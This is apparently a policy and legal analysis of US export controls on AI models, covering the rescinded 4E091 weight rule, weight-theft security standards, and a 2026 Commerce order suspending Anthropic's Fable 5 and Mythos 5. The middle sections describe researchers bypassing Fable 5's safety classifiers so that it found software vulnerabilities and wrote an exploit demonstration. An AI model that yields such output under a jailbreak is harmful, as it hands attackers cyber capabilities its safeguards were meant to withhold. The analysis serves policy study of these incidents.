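This is above the threshold, so 4E091 covers the weights if they are closed and better than the best open model.

If better training methods triple efficiency in a year, a developer can then produce a model of the same ability with 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The second model is as useful to an attacker as the first but doesn't need a licence. At this pace, the 20% efficiency gain needed to bring the model down to the threshold takes about two months. To keep controlling the same level of ability, BIS would have had to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The exemption for weaker models could raise the threshold automatically, but lowering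 it required a new rule.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, amount of training data and number of operations, and that more operations produce a better model for a fixed architecture. It also noted that developers set a compute budget before training begins. A company would therefore know months in advance that it might need a licence.

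Compute is also easier to check than uplift. Two auditors with the same training records should calculate nearly the same number of operations, and a developer can't easily hide using thousands of chips for several months.

The main objection is that BIS's evidence holds for a fixed architecture, but developers keep improving architectures and methods. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

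The threshold also suits general models better than specialised ones. BIS warned in the preamble of models trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts design weapons. Such models can be far smaller than frontier language models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. ECCN 4E091 had no equivalent.

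A count of training operations also excludes what happens after training. A developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each problem, without changing the count.

The exemption for weaker models was also ambiguous. Suppose that the best open model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and that a closed developer with methods three times as efficient used 1.2 × 10^26. Matching the closed model with the open developer's methods would take 3.6 × 10^26 operations, so the closed model is much stronger. But the exemption compares the operations used to train the closed model with the number "needed" to match the open one. The closed model is exempt if that number is 1.5 × 10^26, which is what the open developer used, but covered if it is 5 × 10^25, which is what the closed developer would need with its own methods. The second reading fits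 BIS's stated purpose, but a company could have argued for the first.

These objections matter less if compute is only a first screen before classified tests, as De Mooy proposes, than if it alone determines which models need a licence, as it did under 4E091.

### How the rule ended

In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Trump administration did not repeal the rule that year, although many accounts say it did. Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that the department "has rescinded" the rule, and *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, said the same.

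The rule had taken effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the department said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with countries in its second tier. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler instructed BIS officials not to enforce the rule until its formal rescission, though the headline makes the common mistake of treating the rule as already rescinded.

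An agency can stop enforcing a regulation with an internal instruction, but it has to issue another rule to remove the regulation from the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent such a rule to White House reviewers on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The agency's published agenda had described the rule as a plan to rescind parts of the framework and replace them with a more streamlined one.

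In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule. In May 2026, GAO found that the department had only started to rescind the framework, which was still in the Code. But GAO also decided, according to the law firm Pillsbury, that the instruction not to enforce the framework was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted this one.

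BIS removed the framework, including 4E091, through an interim rule released on 16 November 2026 and effective from 19 November. Most of the rule deals with chips and foreign data centres. BIS wrote in it that the old framework "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

For 18 months, companies faced a licence requirement that officials had promised not to apply. Officials can withdraw such a promise much faster than they can write a new regulation, so a careful company had reason to keep records of any covered weights it sent abroad. Entry 4E091 was still on the list when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter in June 2026, but it would not have stopped foreigners from using the company's models remotely, because BIS had deliberately left remote use unrestricted.

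BIS can still require a licence for particular weights by letter, but since the rescission developers in general have had no public threshold for when they need one. The foreign direct product rule for weights depended on 4E091, so BIS has also lost the specific basis it had created for claiming authority over models trained abroad.

### Protecting weights from theft

A licence requirement affects people who are willing to apply for a licence, but it does not stop a thief from breaking into a developer's network and copying the weights. Prosecuting the thief later does not retrieve the stolen copy. BIS recognised that even one diversion could be irreversible, because anyone with the weights can copy them and send them around the world almost instantly.

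Export controls can still make theft less likely by limiting the number of places where the weights are stored. Suppose each data centre holding a copy has a 2% chance each year of having it stolen, independently of the others. With ten data centres, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A rule that kept copies out of poorly protected sites would reduce the risk further.

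The security conditions in the January 2025 rule were meant to protect model weights from theft. A company using the exception had to store weights in a facility that met the US government's requirements for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to check the facility every year. According to AGORA, the server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. It also needed a programme to detect insider threats, since an employee may be able to copy weights without breaking in.

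Under the most specific condition, companies had to limit the rate at which data could leave through each connection to the weights, allowing no more than its legitimate purpose required. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the whole file within six months, it could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one for sending prompts. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires a speed of about 64 kilobytes a second. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection could carry the same file in a little over two hours.

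Limiting outgoing data to 64 kilobytes a second is a sensible way to make large weights slow to steal, but that is also roughly 10,000 words a second, and a busy chatbot may send its customers more text than that. A speed limit alone would therefore either cripple a popular service or fail to protect it, so the conditions also required a narrow interface. They still left a large gap because they applied only to developers using an exception for exports. A developer that kept its weights in Oregon did not need to meet them, even if its servers were an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

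Security standards that apply wherever the weights are can fill this gap. The best-known scale comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which published five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level is defined by the attacker that the protection should be able to stop:

| RAND level | Attacker the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers |
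| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services |
| SL5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

RAND's advice includes storing weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access and hardening the interfaces through which data can leave. These measures resemble the conditions in the BIS rule. RAND's security scale is more useful than calling a company's security "strong" because it identifies which attackers would still succeed. For example, a model protected to SL3 may be safe from a criminal gang but not from a state determined to steal it.

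Several developers have made voluntary commitments of this kind. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in its 2025 safety framework to recommend stronger protection for more dangerous models. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve certain access. Anthropic designed the standard to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but said it did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. RAND concluded that protecting against such attackers would take years of further work and probably help from national security agencies.

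## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that evening. Anthropic had kept the weights and sold only access to the running models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the requirement 18 days after imposing it, with conditions.

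### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers meant to stop users from hacking infrastructure or getting sensitive biological information. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

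A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told officials about the launch several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

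Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the White House. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Axios describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The order looks better founded if several companies raised concerns than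 if one executive mentioned a problem in passing, but Axios does not name the others.

Accounts of Friday 12 June also differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving further details.

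Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he required an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. He explained how to apply, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and set no end date. Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction, although he cited powers over civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

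### How a nationality rule shut out Americans

Deemed-export rules depend on a person's nationality or permanent residence, so the order covered a Canadian student in Boston as well as a bank in Toronto. A company can block most users in a foreign country by checking where their internet connections come from, and Anthropic already blocked access from China, but location checks cannot identify foreign persons in the United States. Email addresses and payment cards do not show whether a user is a foreign person either. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

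A hastily built check would not have solved the problem. If a service had 20 million users who were foreign persons and its check correctly identified 99% of them, it would still give 200,000 people access without a licence. Few lawyers would recommend relying on such a check when the company could face criminal penalties.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that restricting staff access could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

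Mythos 5 might have been easier to keep running, because its only users were a few organisations that Anthropic knew. Each could in principle have blocked its foreign staff from using the model. But large companies' security teams often include foreign nationals, and separating them from their colleagues on a Friday evening would have been difficult.

### The government's case

The administration did not publish its evidence. Its case comes mainly from anonymous officials and from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account, which he posted on 13 June.

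Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had discovered the jailbreak. Several outlets reported that the partner was Amazon. If so, its warning deserved attention because Amazon had a financial reason to want Fable 5 to succeed. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of Anthropic's computing power.

The government was also worried about the capabilities that the safeguards restricted. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, a serious enough bypass would give a member of the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Amazon's researchers had found a hole within days of the launch, and officials could reasonably ask what a hostile intelligence service would find in three months.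 On this view, the minor flaws in Amazon's report mattered less than the possibility of a much worse bypass that nobody had reported.

According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he declined. Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, even though it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to resist, because it had filed to go public shortly after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

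Security officials already doubted Anthropic's judgement about who should have Mythos. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one addition, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. This history may help explain why Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5.

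### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its statement of 12 June, the company said the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass.

Anthropic later tested this claim against the Amazon report. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also says that all eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Fable 5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with a Chinese model, which American licence requirements would not block.

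Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said it showed the kind of help defenders need from every AI model and called the government's response disproportionate. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories feared that developers would remove useful defensive features from their models to avoid similar restrictions.

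Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. Every current model has narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model whenever someone found one would stop almost all new releases. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say there is no known way to build such guardrails. Anthropic could be expected to block Amazon's technique, but not to guarantee that nobody would find another.

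Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. A few days before the order, Amodei had argued in an essay that officials should have the power to block models that independent assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence and no transparent process. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and some observers saw the order as punishment, which Sacks denied.

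The exploit demonstration weakens Anthropic's technical case. The company did not mention it on 12 June, and later described the whole finding as routine defensive work. But Anthropic's own detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block puts exploit development in a high-risk category that the model should refuse for now. Officials therefore had some reason to see the demonstration as more than a minor slip, although a short demonstration that a flaw is real is much less useful than a finished attack tool, and security teams write them all the time.

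On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this bypass. Nobody in the government has publicly identified anything in Amazon's report that weaker models could not do. The government's worry about an undiscovered, more serious bypass was reasonable, and would have justified asking for a short pause while engineers investigated. It is harder to see how that worry justified a worldwide licence requirement imposed within about a day of Jassy's conversation with Bessent.

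### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. By 18 June, according to Politico, the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging future jailbreaks.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Everyone else still needed a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the restrictions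 on Fable 5 did not change.

The more dangerous version therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models, since it could check a list of known organisations but not the general public. It is harder to reconcile with the official complaint about Fable 5's safeguards.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter explained that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. He wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic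 World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The executive order of 2 June did not create a power to approve models.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic's accounts of Mythos 5 differ. A notice added to its announcement on 1 July says access to both models "is now restored", but the announcement itself says the company had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations, under the approval of 26 June. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other domestic and international partners.

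At the start of July, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to foreign partners, but it had not yet restored access for all of them. Canada's cyber security agency had received Mythos through Glasswing just over a week before the ban, and BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban* left open whether Canadian organisations could use it again. The public had never had access to Mythos 5, so the 1 July notice cannot mean that anyone could sign up for it.

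### The new classifier and the unchecked claims

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained an additional classifier to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and doesn't measure how the safeguards would perform against a new one. If the rate were exactly 99%, one in 100 attempts would get through on average, although Anthropic also monitors accounts for misuse.

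The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If so, the change does little to keep those vulnerabilities from an attacker. Its main security value is in making it harder to use the same technique to access Fable 5's stronger abilities, though Anthropic says the technique never gave access to them.

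According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This would be the most useful independent evidence in the dispute, especially since CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. But the account comes from the company being tested, and it doesn't include the test results or the standard CAISI used.

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence from others |
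|---|---|---|
| Weaker models can reproduce the findings in Amazon's report | Anthropic | Moussouris and Stamos broadly agree, but there is no independent check of the model-by-model results |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | No independent check |
| The old and new safeguards are extraordinarily strong | CAISI, as Anthropic relays it | No published test results to support the wording |
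| The bypass made a cyberweapon usable | Sacks | No public evidence; Moussouris disagrees |
| Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Sacks | Anthropic confirms that it opposed a recall; its sources stress the short deadline and lack of detail |
| A China-linked group had reached Mythos | An anonymous source, according to Tom's Hardware | No public evidence; Anthropic says officials did not raise this when they discussed the bypass |

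### Anthropic's commitments and its severity scale

Anthropic published its own list of commitments on 30 June. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its engineers would work alongside the government's testers. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, share the fixes for testing, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse created by the June executive order. The company said it would set aside staff and computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

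These commitments go further than Lutnick's three conditions in several places. Anthropic called the industry standard voluntary, but its own cooperation had become partly compulsory in practice, because Commerce could bring back the controls if the company stopped.

Anthropic also started a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It proposed sorting the reports by the four criteria described earlier: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Anthropic published a draft scale based on these criteria, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

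An assessor scores a jailbreak on each criterion and adds the scores to find its level. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and one that is already public gets the full score for discoverability. Assessors can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because a fix will take a long time, but they cannot lower it.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding scores on such a scale is roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities, just as adding logarithms multiplies numbers. This makes sense because a jailbreak that is both powerful and easy to use is much worse than one that is only powerful. If a jailbreak gives an attacker no new ability, the harm should be zero however easy the technique is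 to find, but adding the other scores would still produce a positive number. Anthropic therefore added a rule that a jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0.

Under this rule, the June dispute depends almost entirely on the first criterion. If weaker public models really could do everything in Amazon's report, the bypass would score CJS-0, no matter how quickly it worked or how many people knew about it. An agency could reach a different result only by comparing Fable 5 with a particular adversary's tools, or by using the power to raise the level.

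Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate why the comparison matters. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else had would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. A technique can therefore become less severe as public tools catch up, even if the model does not change.

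The scale would have given the two sides shared terms in June, but they probably would still have disagreed. The draft does not establish an independent body to score jailbreaks, and the two sides disputed the facts that a score would depend on.

### Questions in Congress

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

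Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's conversation with the White House. Kessler would not confirm that it had happened, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks. When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job.

His reported testimony leaves the basis for the order unclear. Officials had about a day to assess the bypass between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter, although the government had also tested Fable 5 before its release. Kessler named CAISI as the government's assessor, and by Anthropic's account, CAISI thought highly even of the original safeguards. It might have reached that view only after the order, or it might have judged the safeguards very strong but still not strong enough for a model of this kind.

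Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone equally. Jayapal also criticised this ad hoc approach. Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not use the process in the June executive order.

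Kessler's answer was probably the most important of the hearing. He was telling developers that they might face a licence requirement under export-control law if they declined the voluntary review. A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the June order was "a de-facto licensing regime".

Some Republicans were also dissatisfied with BIS. The agency wanted to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self asked whether Congress should look harder at its policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation meant more national security.

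### GPT-5.6 and later releases

The administration initially suggested that the order would affect only Anthropic. An official told Axios in June that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell below the bar set by Mythos, but that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration first. Within two weeks, this rule also affected OpenAI. On 26 June, the day of the partial Mythos approval, the company gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

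OpenAI did this at the government's request and delayed the full public launch, according to Sobhan. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company did not consider the process quite optimal, and Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. The request affected foreign customers waiting for GPT-5.6 much as a licence requirement would have. But a company that agrees to a request has no formal decision to appeal, and outsiders have no order to examine.

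Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictable policy confuses markets and discourages investors. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) calls export controls a blunt tool and says the partial approval did little to explain when the government would use them.

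GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed in September, after officials had completed the framework for voluntary reviews. The government could offer to review both models and, as Kessler had made clear, could threaten to send a letter.

By December 2026, the early reviews under the June executive order and the outside auditors under the September accord had given the United States parts of a repeatable process. However, both are voluntary, and without a public threshold, developers cannot know in advance whether the government will try to restrict a release.

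The new arrangements also focus on the period before launch. Government testers had already examined Fable 5 before its launch, and the June dispute began when somebody found a bypass afterwards. Auditors under the accord may notice such failures sooner, but neither the accord nor the executive order specifies how serious a failure must be before officials can demand a withdrawal, or how long the developer has to fix it first.

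## Whether using a model remotely is an export

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, it assumed that a company exports a model by letting someone use it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as expanding laws on transfers of sensitive technology to cover mere use. No court has decided whether the assumption is correct. One way to test it is to trace a prompt from a programmer in Toronto to a server in Oregon and back.

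### One prompt, step by step

The programmer, a Canadian citizen, pastes part of her company's payment software into Fable 5 and asks it to look for flaws. Her prompt travels into the United States, so the United States exports nothing at this stage.

Chips in Oregon combine the numbers that represent her prompt with the model's weights and produce a reply, one word or part of a word at a time. The weights stay in the data centre, so she uses the model for a few seconds without ever holding any part of it.

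The reply is then sent north, so it certainly leaves the United States. It may be only a corrected line of her own program. But if it contained the unpublished design of a listed item, Anthropic would have sent controlled technology abroad.

Using a model remotely may also involve exporting some software. National Law Review warned cloud customers that some platforms load small programs onto the user's computer to make the service faster, and that sending those programs counts as transmitting software under the EAR. A chat page or coding tool on a user's laptop could raise the same issue, though such an interface has none of the model's abilities.

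The government could therefore argue that Anthropic exported the weights, access to the model, or the information in the reply.

### The weights and the staff who handle them

Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit export controls most clearly because they are the technology itself. But a programmer in Toronto who uses the model remotely never receives the weights, so a control limited to them would not restrict her access.

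An export control on model weights would affect some of the developer's own staff. Suppose an Indian engineer in San Francisco, who is not a permanent US resident, opens the weights to find out why the model behaves oddly. Under the deemed-export rule, the company has probably exported technology to India, even though the engineer and the file are both in California.

A technical argument against this is that weights, like object code, are not readable by people, and the deemed-export rule excludes object code. BIS avoided the problem in January 2025 by listing weights as technology instead of software. Now that the entry is gone, a developer could make the argument, although an engineer who studies weights can learn much more about a model than a customer who runs it.

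Even if opening the weights is a deemed export, most foreign engineers would not need a licence while the weights are unlisted. The June order changed this for two models. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the order covered releases to Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting rule like this would make it very hard for American developers to attract foreign researchers.

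Employees can also receive controlled information by using a model. Internal versions may be more capable than public ones and may lack their safeguards, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The article recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. A developer with such a plan would log what employees ask its internal models, screen staff, restrict access, train people in the rules and audit the results. These measures are practical for a company that knows its employees, but much less so for a public service with millions of users.

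### What BIS told cloud companies

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. If the customer sent the results abroad, the provider was normally not the exporter.

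The law firms Nixon Peabody (2011) and Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) describe a second opinion, dated 11 January 2011, in which BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need a deemed-export licence merely because it employed foreign IT administrators. This opinion is less useful to an AI developer because it concerned technology that belonged to the provider's customers, whereas the weights belong to the developer.

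The third opinion is the closest to the Toronto case. A company planned to let foreign customers run complete applications on an American server without downloading them. Some of the applications were encryption software on the control list, and some of the users were foreign governments that might have needed a licence for a copy. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security found no export of software and therefore no basis for requiring a licence. If a foreign government could use listed encryption software this way without a licence, it is hard to see why a Canadian programmer would need one to use an unlisted model.

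The 2016 rule on "release" also favours the programmer, because an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals the technology. The replies she inspected do not show the model's weights, architecture or source code.

The government could answer that a large enough collection of replies does reveal something, because a rival can use it for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares the replies to object code, which BIS excludes from deemed exports even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation a release of the model.

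This comparison helps a Canadian student in Boston more than the programmer in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only inside the United States. Sending object code to Canada is an export. The programmer's better argument is that Anthropic sent her neither source code nor object code.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was open to the public. This argument seems weak, because customers could use the model but could not obtain or redistribute it. But if letting the public use a model does not publish it, because nobody receives the model, it is difficult for Commerce to argue that the same use releases it.

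### When an answer is controlled

The EAR define technology by what the information is for, and the ITAR define "technical data" the same way. Technical data includes information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article. The definition applies whether an engineer or a model wrote the information. Just Security points out that a detailed schematic for missile guidance is equally dangerous in a leaked document and in a chat window.

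The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the Just Security article, tested whether this could already happen. Working with an ITAR expert, it asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Each model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows that the legal problem exists but not how much the answers would help a weapons programme.

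A model's output will often be exempt from export controls because it repeats information from public documents. But a model can also combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published. The ITAR's exemption for information in the public domain is also narrower than the EAR's exemption for published information. And a private reply to one customer is not itself a publication, even if anyone can open an account.

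If a model's answer contains controlled data, the developer is probably the exporter, since the user receives the data and the developer chooses who gets an account and which requests to block. The government can impose civil penalties without proving intent, so the developer may be liable even if the model disclosed the data because of a jailbreak.

Two BIS opinions leave open the possibility that using a model remotely can involve an export of technology. BIS wrote in 2009 that a cloud provider could export technology by sending unpublished manuals or giving technical assistance, and in 2014 that "there may be export of technology" even when no software leaves the server. Explaining a difficult manufacturing process, as a frontier model can, resembles a consultant's technical assistance more than it resembles renting out a computer.

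But export rules rely on someone examining each transfer. Classifying one set of drawings can take an expert several hours, and whether they can be sent also depends on the recipient. In an example from Just Security, a company may be able to send information to a Canadian in Canada without a licence. Sharing the same information with a South African in the United States may trigger deemed-export rules, and the company may not send it to a Russian in Russia at all. A manufacturer can work this out before sending the drawings, but a chatbot has to answer in seconds, often without reliable information about the user.

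Suppose a service sends 50 million replies a day and 500 of them, or one in 100,000, contain controlled information. A filter that catches 99% of the controlled replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would miss 5 and flag about 50,500, of which about 99% would be harmless. If an expert needed two hours to check each flagged reply, the company would need more than 12,000 full-time reviewers. It could block all flagged replies instead, but then users would lose about 50,000 harmless replies every day, and the 5 controlled replies the filter missed would still get through.

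The reply the programmer receives probably contains nothing the rules cover. BIS has listed some technology for developing "intrusion software" since 2022, but it exempts exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. An answer that finds a bug in her company's own code looks much more like defensive work than the export of an attack tool. The government would have a stronger case for treating the reply as a controlled export if she asked for a finished tool to break into a bank.

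### The best argument for the government

The government's position is stronger if it justifies restricting access as a way to control outputs. Fable 5 could produce dangerous cyber information on request, and Amazon's researchers had shown that its safeguards sometimes failed. Nobody could check every reply in advance, so the only reliable way to keep foreign users from getting controlled information was to block their access to the model. Rozenshtein calls this a prophylactic argument and says it depends on whether the safeguards work.

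Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives a similar defence. Export controls have always covered intangible technology. On this view, it is prudent to stop a possible deemed export before settling the technical dispute, because an official who waits for proof may get it only after an attack.

The distinction between using software and receiving it can also seem artificial. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, commenting on the 2014 opinion, observed that someone who runs a program on an American server uses it exactly as if it were on a local hard drive. Similarly, a foreign intelligence service that wants exploits from a model may not care where the weights are stored.

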